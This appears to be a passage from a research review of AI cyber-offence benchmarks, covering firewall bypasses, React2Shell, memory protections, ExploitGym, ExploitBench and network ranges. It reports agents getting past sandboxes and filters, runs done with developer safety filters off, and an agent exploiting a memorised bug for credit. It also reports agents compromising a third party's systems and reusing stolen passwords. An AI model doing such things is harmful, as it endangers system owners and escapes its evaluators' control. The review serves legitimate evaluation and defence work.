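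The ModSecurity and Coraza rows are hard to reconcile. Both engines ran version 4.8.0 of the Core Rule Set at the same level, yet one let through half of the payloads written with the examples and the other let through almost none. The gap was far smaller for payloads written without the examples. Either the engines process the first set of payloads differently or the two test set-ups weren't equivalent.

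A payload that passes the filter can still fail as an attack. Karakoc and Yilmaz found that, of the 813 payloads with which another system had passed ModSecurity at level 1, 11.2 per cent were malformed and 29.3 per cent were always-true statements that they considered no real threat. The GPT-4o system with examples did better, as 98.36 per cent of its payloads ran on the test database. At least 48 per cent must have both run on the database and passed ModSecurity at level 1. The paper's summary gives a "bypass rate" of 22.73 per cent for the best system without those examples, but that figure counts the database test as an eleventh filter. The average over the ten actual WAFs is 18.6 per cent.

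Other papers from 2026 address this question but don't answer it. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) lists WAFs among the reasons agents do worse in realistic environments, but it takes this claim from earlier work and builds its own 70 targets from Vulhub and a similar collection. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) observed agents altering their payloads to get past defences on the attacked machine rather than in front of it.

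### React2Shell

In December 2025, firewall rules had to protect a large part of the web against CVE-2025-55182, also called React2Shell. The flaw, which had the maximum severity score of 10.0, affected React, a widely used library for building websites, and Next.js, a framework based on it. An attacker could run commands on a server by sending it one request. The attack didn't require an account, so a login in the application didn't prevent it.

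A researcher reported the flaw to Meta on 29 November, and the fixed versions came out on 3 December. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025), published the same day as the fix, shows that the company had put a blocking rule in place on 2 December. The rule covered both free and paying customers and blocked by default, so a site owner behind Cloudflare's network could have some protection before the patch was public. F5, another WAF maker, points out that a company can usually update its filter far faster than its application code, which gives it time to patch safely. Organisations take weeks to find and patch every copy of a flaw, so a rule that works for even a few days is valuable.

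None of these companies described the rules as a replacement for the patch. Cloudflare told customers to update React immediately even with its filter in place. HAProxy, which makes reverse-proxy software, claimed protection against "most attack vectors" and told users to plan updates to the applications behind the proxy.

Attackers soon tried to bypass the rules. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* lists additional rules against bypasses of the first rule. Miggo's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* reported that attackers were getting past the rules of major providers, though Miggo sells security products and gave no count of successful attacks.

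Vercel, which develops Next.js and hosts websites, offered outside researchers $50,000 for each new way to bypass its web application firewall (WAF). According to Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025), 116 researchers took part, and the company updated the filter 20 times in 48 hours. CyberScoop reported that Vercel paid $1 million for 20 distinct bypasses. Skilled researchers with a strong incentive could evidently bypass the filter even while Vercel was improving it. Each bypass they found also led to a fix that protected every site on the platform. A firewall in a benchmark doesn't change in this way, so an agent that has bypassed it once can do so again with the same request.

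Vercel blocked more than six million exploit attempts in the weeks after the disclosure, 2.3 million of them within 24 hours. The security company GreyNoise recorded 8.1 million attempted attacks on its sensors, according to CyberScoop. These figures measure the volume of attacks, and judging how well the filters worked would also require a count of the attacks that got through.

Vercel could count the attacks that got past its WAF because it had added a second protection, inside the servers that run its customers' code, which stopped the exploit even when a request passed the WAF. Vercel's chief technology officer, who posts as cramforce, wrote that the two layers allowed the company to measure the WAF's effect on React2Shell, and that the WAF was "very effective". His post gives no percentage, and Vercel has an interest in the answer, but the method is sound and evaluators could copy it.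 The company's chief executive noted in a post on Vercel's work that many people regard filters in general as a "bandaid".

In *$170k in Bypasses* (2026), Hacktron, one of the teams that Vercel paid, thinks that a persistent and creative attacker will always get through, because a general filter works without exact information about how the application behind it will interpret a request. After the contest, the team gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the same problem. The model achieved little when it had only an example of the attack and no way to test its ideas. When the team then gave it a reconstruction of the firewall's rules and a local copy of the whole set-up to experiment on, it found every bypass the team had found by hand.

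This was an informal trial in which the model could be sure that bypasses existed, and the team had built the reconstruction from its own discoveries. It still weakens the *PACEbench* conclusion considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro is from the same generation as the models that scored zero, and the reconstructed filter used Coraza, one of the three engines in the benchmark. The model had lacked information about the filter and feedback from it. The rules of open-source WAFs are public, so some attackers can get both. Attackers facing a private filter have to learn from its responses, and its owner may notice the probing.

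Cloudflare responded to React2Shell on 5 December with an emergency change to how its WAF processed requests, and the change caused a global outage, according to Check Point's *What is React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182) in plain English*. Check Point sells a competing WAF and used the incident to advertise it.

In May, Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) announced a group of new flaws in the same software. Some let attackers bypass middleware and proxies, code that runs before the requested page and that many sites use to check logins. Some older WAF rules already gave protection, but Cloudflare again advised everyone to update at once.

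### When the protection is itself a way in

Attackers can also exploit flaws in the firewall or gateway itself. Many of these products are exposed to the internet by design, and the systems that manage them often have broad control over the rest of the network. Target containers usually don't include firewalls or gateways, so a test can't show which attacks they would stop or make possible.

Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (April 2026) covers flaws in two security management products. CVE-2026-20079 is in the program that administrators use to manage Cisco's Secure Firewall, and lets an attacker without an account run commands through its web interface. CVE-2026-21643 is in FortiClient EMS, which companies use to manage Fortinet's security software on employees' computers. Neither product is a WAF, and the notice doesn't describe any break-ins. But an intruder who controls a firewall's management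 system may be able to switch off protection for many machines, which is worse than the compromise of a single website. The danger is greatest when the management system is open to the internet.

Filters can also have flaws. CVE-2026-33691 is a weakness in the Core Rule Set that lets some attacks through. In a mailing-list thread hosted by Openwall (2026), a poster claimed that attackers could also use it to disable ModSecurity. A reply pointed out that one of the web pages offered as evidence did not exist, and the stronger claims remain unconfirmed.

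The earlier formula, *q* = *ps* + *r*, shows when an extra layer is worth having. Suppose it lowers the survival rate from *s*₀ to *s*₁ but adds *d* to the chance that the attacker gets in by another route. The layer makes a break-in less likely as long as

*d* < *p*(*s*₀ − *s*₁).

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent exploits an SQL injection in 60 per cent of attempts, and a filter lets through 30 per cent of the exploits that would otherwise work. The right-hand side is then 0.6 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.42, so the filter would have to add 42 percentage points of new risk to do more harm than good, and hardly any product adds that much. For the missing permission check in Tutor LMS, however, *s*₀ and *s*₁ are nearly equal when the filter uses general rules, so the college would gain almost no protection against that flaw and would have one more product to keep patched.

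## Memory protections and the shared host kernel

After a hostile request gets past the filter and the login, it still has to make the vulnerable program misbehave in a way the attacker can use. This is often the hardest part of exploiting a memory error, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it is supposed to use. The program usually just crashes. Attackers want code execution, where the program runs instructions they choose, but compilers, kernels and some large programs include protections that make this difficult.

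Unlike a firewall, memory protections are at least partly present in almost any target container, even if its designer never thought about them. Some come with the container image, and others come from the host machine the evaluator uses.

### Five protections

Address randomisation puts a program's code, libraries and data at unpredictable positions in memory each time the program starts. An attacker who exploits a memory error usually needs to know where something is, so an exploit with a hard-coded address tends to crash the program instead of taking it over. Full protection also requires the program to be compiled so that it can run from any position. Otherwise the kernel can move the libraries but not the program's own code.

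A stack canary is a secret value used to detect one common kind of memory damage. While a function runs, the program stores in memory the address where it will continue afterwards, and an attacker who overwrites that address can redirect the program. The compiler adds instructions that place the canary beside the address and check it before the function ends. If the canary has changed, the program stops. Canaries do not detect memory errors that damage other data.

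The V8 heap sandbox is specific to V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Edge and the server software Node.js. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that it isolates the memory holding a web page's JavaScript objects, so that a bug in V8 does not give direct access to the rest of the browser. The browser's separate process sandbox limits what the whole process can request from the operating system.

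Kernel address randomisation applies the same idea to the kernel, which loads at a different position each time the machine boots. That position stays the same for every program and container until the next restart. The protection matters only when someone attacks the kernel, for instance to gain administrator rights from an ordinary account or to break out of a container.

Limits on user namespaces instead keep attackers away from some of the kernel's code. A user namespace lets an ordinary process act as administrator over a private set of accounts, with no extra rights outside the namespace. This helps isolate programs, but it also lets the process reach kernel code that Linux otherwise reserves for real administrators, such as the code for mounting file systems. Some administrators therefore forbid ordinary processes from creating user namespaces, which leaves any flaws in that code in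 place but lets fewer people reach them.

### What comes with the image and what comes from the host

In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) switched all of these protections on and off for a benchmark of 898 known bugs, and their appendix describes how. The table follows their settings and adds the system-call filter that Docker applies to containers.

| Protection | How it is set | Comes with the image? |
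|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | Compiler option | Yes |
| Code that can run from any position | Compiler option | Yes |
| V8 heap sandbox | Option when building V8 | Yes |
| Address randomisation | Operating-system setting | No |
| Kernel address randomisation | Option when the kernel boots | No |
| Limits on user namespaces | Kernel setting | No |
| System-call filter | Container software, enforced by the kernel | No |

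Linux has a single address randomisation setting for the whole machine, which can be off, partial or full. Docker lets an evaluator change a kernel setting for one container only if the kernel keeps a separate copy of that setting for each container, so an evaluator cannot change randomisation this way. A process can also turn off randomisation for a program it starts, but Docker's default filter blocks this.

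Suppose two laboratories download the same image. One runs it on a Linux server with full address randomisation. The other runs it on a machine where a researcher turned randomisation off for debugging and never turned it back on. An exploit that relies on a fixed address may work every time in the second laboratory and almost never in the first, although the agent, the program and the bug are identical. Publishing the image doesn't prevent this, because each laboratory supplies its own kernel.

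Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on three types of machine, so they could easily have had this problem. They set address randomisation explicitly, and they gave each kernel target its own virtual machine so that the kernel version and settings stay the same wherever the test runs.

Docker's default filter blocks around 44 of more than 300 system calls, according to the company's documentation. A container without extra privileges can't create new user namespaces, even if the host allows it. Kubernetes, which many companies use to run large numbers of containers, has long left such a filter off unless an administrator turns it on. A target container on a researcher's laptop may therefore be more tightly confined than the same program in production.

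Stronger protection on the host can also break a test. The sanitizers (error detectors) in CyberGym's programs reserve fixed regions of memory for their records. When some Linux distributions increased the randomness of memory positions from 28 bits to 32, programs with older sanitizers sometimes crashed at start-up. The usual fix was to lower the host's setting or use a newer compiler. A grader that counts any crash as a success could credit an agent for a start-up crash, though comparing the result with a repaired copy of the program would normally reveal the mistake.

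### Bugs that these protections leave alone

Address randomization and stack canaries do nothing against an SQL injection, in which the database runs a valid command, or against a missing permission check like the one in Tutor LMS. The survival rate *s* is about one for such bugs.

CVE-Bench consists of web applications, and memory protections appear to be irrelevant to most of its flaws. Switching off address randomisation on the host would probably change the scores very little. These protections matter far more for browsers, kernels and programs that process images or video, though they occasionally matter for web software too, as PHP2Shell showed. For a typical web flaw, a container's realism depends much more on the missing firewall and login than on the host kernel.

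### ExploitGym

ExploitGym appeared in May 2026 with 898 tasks. Of these, 520 use ordinary programs and libraries from 161 open-source projects such as the video tool FFmpeg, 185 use V8, and 193 use the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, the compiled program, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it. This is considerably more help than agents get in CVE-Bench's one-day setting, although Wang and colleagues withheld the patch.

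The agent then has two hours and one attempt to turn the triggering input into code execution. To prove success, it must read a flag stored where only code with higher privileges can reach it. A second AI agent reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the exploit used the intended bug.

With the protections off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. Wang and colleagues then switched the protections on and reran the tasks each model had solved. The table shows the number of successes before and after.

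| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 | 6% |
| Four other models combined | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 | 0% |

The four other models are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1. Standard protections let through more than a quarter of Mythos Preview's exploits, but someone who had tested only the other four models would have concluded that these protections stop AI agents completely. The survival rate evidently depends on the attacker as much as the defence, so a figure measured on one model can't safely be applied to another.

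GPT-5.4's work on one V8 bug shows how much a container without protections can leave out. The input that triggered the bug crashed only a debug build of V8 and caused a harmless error message in the normal build. The agent still developed the bug into a complete exploit, but with address randomisation and the sandboxes back on, it no longer achieved code execution.

In the model *q* = *ps* + *r*, Mythos Preview's score without protections is *p* = 157/898, or 17.5 per cent, and its survival rate is *s* = 45/157, or 28.7 per cent. Then

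*q* = 0.175 × 0.287 + *r* = 0.050 + *r*.

Testing on an unprotected target therefore overstates the model's chance of success on a protected one, unless other routes add at least 12.5 percentage points. For GPT-5.5, the first term is 21/898, or 2.3 per cent, and other routes would have to add 11 percentage points.

### How far to trust the survival rates

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had only one attempt at each task, and agents' results vary between attempts. Some of the 157 successes would have failed on a second attempt even with nothing changed, so the protections don't account for the entire drop to 45. On a different set of V8 bugs, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two out of three attempts at the bugs it could exploit. If its ExploitGym successes were about as repeatable, about 105 of the 157 would have recurred in a rerun without the protections. The survival rate would then be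 45/105, or 43 per cent, instead of 29. Running every task several times under both conditions would show how much of the drop the protections caused, but it would cost far more.

An agent that failed a task with the protections off might have succeeded on a second try with them on, simply by choosing a better approach. Rerunning only the successes leaves those cases out of the 45, so the 5.0 per cent is probably a little low as well.

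The two-hour limit presumably also lowers success rates most in the runs with protections, because getting past a protection takes extra work. Even without protections, Mythos Preview ran out of time on 24 per cent of tasks and GPT-5.5 on 36 per cent. In a longer test without protections, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks after two hours and showed no clear plateau by six. A two-hour test would have recorded GPT-6 Astra's 12-hour adaptation of its browser exploit as a failure.

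Agents in ExploitGym could reset the target to a clean state and retry as often as they liked, whereas each failed attempt on a live server might crash the program. The agents also had the exact compiled program and its launch script, so, unlike many outside attackers, they knew which protections they faced.

Wang and colleagues also ran the V8 engine alone, in a small command-line program without the browser's process sandbox. The 17 surviving V8 exploits are therefore not 17 ways to take over a computer through a web page.

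Wang and colleagues can turn each protection on or off separately, but their published survival figures compare only two settings, with no protections and with all of them. We therefore can't tell how many of the 82 exploits that Mythos Preview lost on ordinary programs failed because of canaries and how many because of address randomisation. GPT-5.5 kept 8 of 22 kernel exploits and Mythos Preview kept 3 of 12, but with counts this small, the difference could easily be chance.

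The comparison between the two leading models isn't quite even either. Anthropic ran its own models and gave Mythos Preview an additional instruction file. Mythos Preview's attempts were also assessed only by a judge based on Claude. In a check against human experts on 58 attempts, a judge based on GPT-5.5 was right every time, while the Claude judge twice accepted an exploit for an unrelated bug. The experts had rejected 28 of the 58, so the Claude judge wrongly accepted about 7 per cent of the attempts it should have rejected. At that rate, roughly five of the 157 successes would be mistaken, too few to change the overall picture.

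All the main runs had the developers' safety filters switched off. With OpenAI's ordinary filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task. An attacker who used the public service without bypassing those filters would have done much worse than these scores, whatever protections the target had.

### Flags captured through other bugs

Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, so the two models are almost level by this measure. Their official scores are lower, by 69 and 90 respectively, because the judge ruled that in those cases the agent reached the secret without using the intended bug.

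Manual inspection of the records showed that agents often noticed a more useful flaw near the one they were studying and switched to it. Less often, an agent decided that the intended bug was impossible to exploit and looked for another, in a few cases by running the program on many automatically generated inputs. The judge also rejects attempts that only reproduce a published exploit. That rule makes sense in a test of skill, but a real attacker would use a published exploit.

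Such captures are evidence that a score tied to one bug omits part of the danger. Strictly, *r* covers routes that the container lacks, whereas these routes were in the container but the scoring did not count them. The effect is much the same for the owner of a deployed copy as old as the one tested. Many deployed copies will be newer, with some of these other flaws already fixed.

Even if every extra capture had survived the protections, Mythos Preview would have 45 + 69 = 114 break-ins on protected targets, compared with an official score of 157 on unprotected ones. GPT-5.5 would have 21 + 90 = 111, compared with 120. The official scores would therefore still overstate success against protected targets, though only slightly for GPT-5.5. The real number of survivors is surely lower, but Wang and colleagues didn't rerun these attempts.

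### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), published the same month, uses 41 bugs in ordinary release builds of V8, with the heap sandbox, address randomisation and canaries on from the start. The agent gets a description of the bug and the patch that fixes it, but no separate triggering input, although many patches include a test that comes close to one. It has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one tool call, and three attempts at each bug.

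The benchmark records 16 intermediate steps, so a failed attempt still shows how far the agent got. Automatic checks, not an AI judge, award each step. Before awarding the steps that show control over memory, the grader runs the exploit three times with different memory layouts, and the exploit must work every time. Agents submitted 429 programs with a hardcoded memory address, and none earned credit for it.

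The table shows the number of bugs, out of 41, on which a model reached each stage in at least one of its three attempts. The three models not shown never got as far as controlling memory inside the sandbox.

| Model | Triggered the bug | Controlled memory inside V8's sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
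| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The publicly available models gained control inside the sandbox 54 times and escaped it twice, or about 4 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview escaped on 21 of 35 bugs, or 60 per cent, and the sandbox stopped it on the other 14. Lee and Brumley describe escape as almost certain for Mythos Preview, but they count only the 21 bugs on which it had already succeeded.

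The totals vary slightly with how the test is run. GPT-5.5 achieved code execution on one bug when it used OpenAI's own agent software, at a cost of $17.80. Cheng and colleagues, who work with Anthropic's models, count 21 bugs for Mythos Preview because they also include results from a variant in which the test software prompted the model to keep going. The sources also disagree about who ran the tests. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied credit for its service and had no part in the measurements, while Cheng and colleagues report that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and the benchmark's authors verified the results.

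Mythos Preview's attempts cost about $204 each on average, or roughly $25,000 for all 123 attempts and $1,400 for each bug it exploited. The agents in the original CVE-Bench experiments cost less than $2 per attempt. Protections thus raise the price of an attack even when they don't prevent it. But the attacker pays this price once and can then use the exploit on every copy with the same version and settings. Google pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of a V8 bug in its own contest, so these amounts are not prohibitive for anyone who values the result.

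Lee and Brumley warn against treating ExploitBench scores as the success rate of attacks on deployed software. Their agents knew the exact build, which an attacker may have to guess. An attacker may also need to avoid monitoring software and keep control of the machine afterwards, and ExploitBench tests neither. The results do include some evidence about reliability. For one bug, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, although the publicly known exploits for it depended partly on luck.

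### Why the two benchmarks give such different numbers

With protections on, Mythos Preview exploited 17 of the 185 V8 bugs in ExploitGym (9 per cent) and 18 of the 41 in ExploitBench (44 per cent). Both groups published in the same month.

| | ExploitGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | 898, in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | 41, all in V8 |
| Help for the agent | Triggering input; no patch | Patch; no separate triggering input |
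| Protections | Off, then on for tasks already solved | On throughout |
| Attempts | One, limited to two hours | Three, limited to 300 turns each |
| Agent software | Recommended tool for each model | Same simple tool for every model |
| Success | Flag captured through the intended bug | Code execution, with credit for earlier steps |

The choice of bugs probably explains much of the gap. ExploitBench draws on a public tracker of V8 exploits, so people had already shown interest in attacking this kind of bug. ExploitGym includes many crashes found by automated testing, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge some of their tasks may be impossible. The number of attempts also matters. If Mythos Preview succeeded in about two thirds of its attempts at the 18 bugs, a single attempt at all 41 would have produced around 12 successes, or 29 per cent.

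The amount of work allowed seems less important, since Mythos Preview averaged 289 model calls in two hours on ExploitGym, close to ExploitBench's limit of 300 turns. The patch may well have helped more than a triggering input, since it shows exactly which code was wrong.

Which percentage to use for "V8 with protections" depends on the purpose. ExploitBench better indicates what an attacker could do when choosing among published bugs, because that attacker will pick those that look exploitable. ExploitGym is more useful to a defender who has a long list of crashes and wants to know how many are dangerous.

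### Models released since May 2026

Scores on both benchmarks have risen quickly. Penligent, relaying figures from OpenAI, gives ExploitBench scores of 73.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 74.2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 78 per cent for Claude Mythos 5. These scores include partial credit, so they are not success rates. Mythos Preview scored 74.2 per cent but achieved code execution on only about half of the bugs.

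In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had produced complete exploits in 222 of 410 attempts, or 54 per cent, counting runs with and without encouragement to continue. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100 per cent. To get full credit for a bug, the model had to achieve code execution in at least one of five attempts.

OpenAI suspects its model's perfect score is too high because the training data included some of these bugs. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned bug, recalled a different V8 flaw from 2024, and received full credit for exploiting that instead. An attacker could use the same exploit against anyone still running a version with that flaw, but it would fail against an up-to-date browser.

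To avoid this problem, OpenAI built a similar test from 20 serious V8 bugs that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 39.0 per cent for Astra and 11.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws during the test.

The fall from 100 to 39 per cent looks like proof that memorisation produced most of the original score, but the two figures probably count different things. OpenAI describes the newer result as a rate of code execution, which suggests the share of all attempts that succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 39 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success in five would be

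1 − (1 − 0.39)⁵ ≈ 0.92.

Some bugs are harder than others, so the true figure would be lower than 92 per cent, but much of the difference could still come from the counting method.

Penligent reports a score of 33.7 per cent on ExploitGym for GPT-5.6 Sol with longer runs, compared with 13.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 in two hours. OpenAI and Anthropic now use a revised version with 869 tasks, and both report that their newest models do better than their predecessors. Anthropic had each model judge its own exploits, which is a weaker check than the original. Neither company reports how many exploits still work with the protections on, so the rates of 29 and 18 per cent from May remain the best available. Those rates are probably too low for the strongest current models, because the share of exploits that still worked rose steeply from GPT-5.4 to Mythos Preview.

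OpenAI's experts did test Astra on a protected kernel. They gave it the source code of a hardened operating system, an initial goal and no further advice. Within 12 hours it had discovered several unknown flaws and used one to gain higher privileges from an ordinary account. OpenAI hasn't named the system. If it was Linux, or if Astra could do the same on Linux, the result would matter especially for containers, because they share the host's kernel. A break-in through a course website could then spread to whatever else the hosting company runs on that server, even though the website's flaw had nothing to do with memory.

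Evaluators face the same risk from the agents they test, and agents running ExploitGym have already compromised a third party's systems. In another of OpenAI's tests, Astra broke 10 of 22 pieces of software modelled on those the company uses internally, including programs that read files and proxies that control outgoing traffic. GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. OpenAI points out that containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines surround such software in its own systems, so an agent that broke one piece would still have several barriers to cross.

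## The same vulnerabilities inside networks of several machines

An intruder who takes over the college's course website controls one machine, but the student records may be on another. Tests on single containers end at the first machine, so several research groups have joined such targets into small networks, where an agent has to break into a machine at the edge and use it to reach others further in. The extra machines might make an agent less successful, because it has more to search and more steps to get right, but they might also help it, because a neighbouring machine can hold a password that a lone container doesn't.

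### How RangeFactory joins containers into chains

Putting two vulnerable containers on one network doesn't necessarily let an attacker get from the first to the second. The Tutor LMS flaw lets a stranger delete course records but not run commands on the server, so by itself it doesn't help an intruder reach an internal payroll system. Even when the first exploit gives the right kind of access, the second may fail when launched from the compromised machine, for example because a network rule blocks a connection it needs or the machine lacks a required tool.

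*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang et al., 2026) used AI agents to work out which vulnerabilities fit together, starting with 257 ready-made environments from Vulhub and *CVE-Factory*. One agent attacked each environment, and a second tested what the break-in made possible, such as running commands, reading files or contacting other machines. This succeeded for 239 of the environments.

The software then tried to fit these vulnerabilities into five network designs. Each design has three layers, with one vulnerable machine in each, and comes in four sizes. Of 23,789 proposed combinations, the software rejected 92 per cent because at least one step's prerequisites were not met. An agent with full exploit instructions attacked the remaining 1,840 networks, and Jiang and colleagues kept the 1,148 in which it reached the last machine. These contain 287 different attack chains, each in four network sizes.

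Evaluators usually build such networks by hand and end up with only a few. The UK AI Security Institute's The Last Ones, for instance, is a single 32-step attack. Automatic construction gives far more variety and seems to preserve the original vulnerabilities. In 146 of the 150 automatically built networks audited, the vulnerabilities behaved as they had in their original containers.

### From the first machine to the third

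Four models each had one attempt at every network under each condition, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour. In the best-informed condition, the agent received a map of the network, the services on the target machines, the CVE for each and any passwords the route required, but no exploit code. The first three columns of figures are for this condition, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Took the first machine | Took all three | Took all three, once past the first | Took all three with only a map | Took all three with only the entry address |
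|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8 | 55.7 | 75.5 | 20.1 | 15.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8 | 41.2 | 65.6 | 14.9 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8 | 36.2 | 62.6 | 11.7 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3 | 23.5 | 53.0 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

A score for the first machine clearly overstates the chance of reaching the third. But the later machines were not harder for the agents that got to them. Kimi-K3 reached the second machine in 64.2 per cent of runs, so its overall result breaks down as

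0.738 × 0.870 × 0.868 ≈ 0.557.

It failed to take 26 per cent of the first machines, but only 13 per cent of the second and third machines it had the chance to attack.

Cubing the single-container score of 0.738 gives a 40 per cent chance of taking three machines, but the true figure was 56 per cent. For GPT-5.6-Luna, the same calculation gives 9 per cent, and the true figure was 23.5 per cent. The estimates are too low, probably because the runs that get past the first machine are mostly those with flaws the model is good at exploiting. Jiang and colleagues can't separate this effect from the difficulty of a long attack, since they never started an agent at the second machine.

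GPT-5.6-Luna typically stopped after 86 tool calls and 27 minutes, compared with 138 calls and 45 minutes for Kimi-K3, so some of GPT-5.6-Luna's failures may have happened because it stopped too early. The test included no models from Anthropic or Google.

### A list of flaws helps more than a map

Giving Kimi-K3 a map of the network raised its success rate by less than five points. Also giving it a list of the services, CVEs and passwords raised it by another 36. An agent can draw much of the map itself by scanning, but it can't so easily work out which of dozens of services has an exploitable flaw. The models may also have recognised some of the published CVEs from their training data, which would make the list even more useful.

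The missing information hinders the agent more the further the attack has to go. In its complete runs with only the entry address, Kimi-K3 compromised at least one machine 46 per cent of the time and all three 15 per cent of the time. It therefore failed to turn two thirds of its footholds into a full compromise, compared with a quarter when it had the list. *RangeFactory* reports in its summary that agents failed to complete the chain after 24.5 to 47.0 per cent of footholds, but this range covers only agents that already knew every CVE and password on the route, and an outsider attacking a company would usually know much less.

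Enlarging the network had a smaller effect. Jiang and colleagues kept the attack chain the same and increased the number of visible machines from about 7 to about 50. Success fell by around ten percentage points for every model, from 60.8 to 50.2 per cent for Kimi-K3 and from 29.0 to 19.2 per cent for GPT-5.6-Luna. The agents made 51 to 74 per cent more tool calls. At the largest size, Kimi-K3's typical run took almost the full hour allowed, so a longer limit might have recovered some of the loss. However, these agents already knew which services to attack. The extra machines would presumably hinder an agent more if it had to check each one.

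These figures are less certain than the large number of networks suggests, because tests of the same chain at four sizes are not independent. Jiang and colleagues therefore count 287 cases and put a cautious margin of 8 points on each success rate and 16 on the effect of size, which means size might have no effect. Success did fall at every increase in size for all four models, but by an oddly regular 3.2 to 3.7 points each time. With 287 runs behind each figure, chance alone would normally make the drops vary more, so the ten-point estimate needs to be replicated by another group.

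### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

AgentCyberRange, which Liu and colleagues published in June 2026, tests web attacks separately from movement inside a network. The web part has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real applications, including WordPress, the data tool DataEase and the image generator ComfyUI. Of these flaws, 56 were already public and 18 were unknown until the researchers reported them to the developers. The other 36 don't exist in any deployed copy because the evaluators created them, for instance by removing a WordPress check that stops users from reading files outside a certain folder.

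The agent has no source code and must attack the application through its web pages, within 150 steps. At the lowest of three information levels, it gets only the web address. The second level adds which pages are vulnerable, and the third adds the type of flaw on each. In the network part, the first level gives the address of the entry point, the second adds a map, and the third adds the CVEs, misconfigurations and other hints. The table gives the percentage of goals reached, averaged over three attempts.

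| Model | Web: address only | Web: pages | Web: pages and types | Network: entry only | Network: map | Network: map and flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1 | 32.1 | 33.0 | 31.7 | 32.5 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 23.9 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 30.1 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 17.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 16.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 14.7 |
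| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0 | 12.1 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 13.0 |

GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex agent software, succeeded on 16.1% of the web tasks, and on 32.1% when told which pages to attack. Also telling it the type of flaw added only one percentage point. These results suggest that it found on its own about half of the flaws it could exploit when shown the page. But it failed on two thirds of the flaws even when told both the page and the type, so exploiting flaws was a larger obstacle than finding them within 150 steps.

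Flaws deep in the application were the hardest to find. GPT-5.5 found 35 per cent of the flaws that were two actions away from the front page and 11 per cent of those six actions away. A page that appears only after a customer has logged in and placed an order is easy to miss. The description of a published CVE often includes the page to attack, so the difficulty of searching matters mainly for flaws that nobody has described.

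Given only the address, GPT-5.5 found 31 of the 110 flaws in at least one of its three attempts, but only 17 in more than one. An attacker who makes three attempts should therefore expect to find about 28 per cent of the flaws, not 16.

### Inside the company networks

The second part of AgentCyberRange simulates eight company networks with 156 machines in total. Only 43 machines are on the planned attack routes. The other 113 are decoys or supporting services, so an agent that attacks everything will waste most of its effort. To prove that it controls a machine, the agent has to create a file there, sometimes in a folder that only an administrator can write to. It has 500 steps and two hours.

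GPT-5.5 reached 31.7 per cent of the goals without hints. The network and website parts have different targets, and the network part allows over three times as many steps, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 found internal networks easier than websites. The percentages are consistent with a total of 41 scored goals, which would mean that GPT-5.5 reached an average of 13 without hints and 19 with all the hints. Across its attempts with all the hints, it reached 68.3 per cent of the goals at least once.

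With so few goals, small differences between models mean little. *Range* scores also depend heavily on which of the eight networks the agent attacks. The best agents captured nearly everything in some networks and got no further than the entry point in others. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes this as a general problem with tests of whole networks, which take so much work to build that evaluators have too few for reliable comparisons.

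In one network, GPT-5.5 broke into a reporting program and found in its database the administrator's password for a second website. It used that password to enter the next part of the network, took control of the second site's server and reused a key to gain full rights there. From there it reached a third machine, but it never completed the planned route. A single-container test would have recorded only the first break-in, and its rules might have prohibited using the password.

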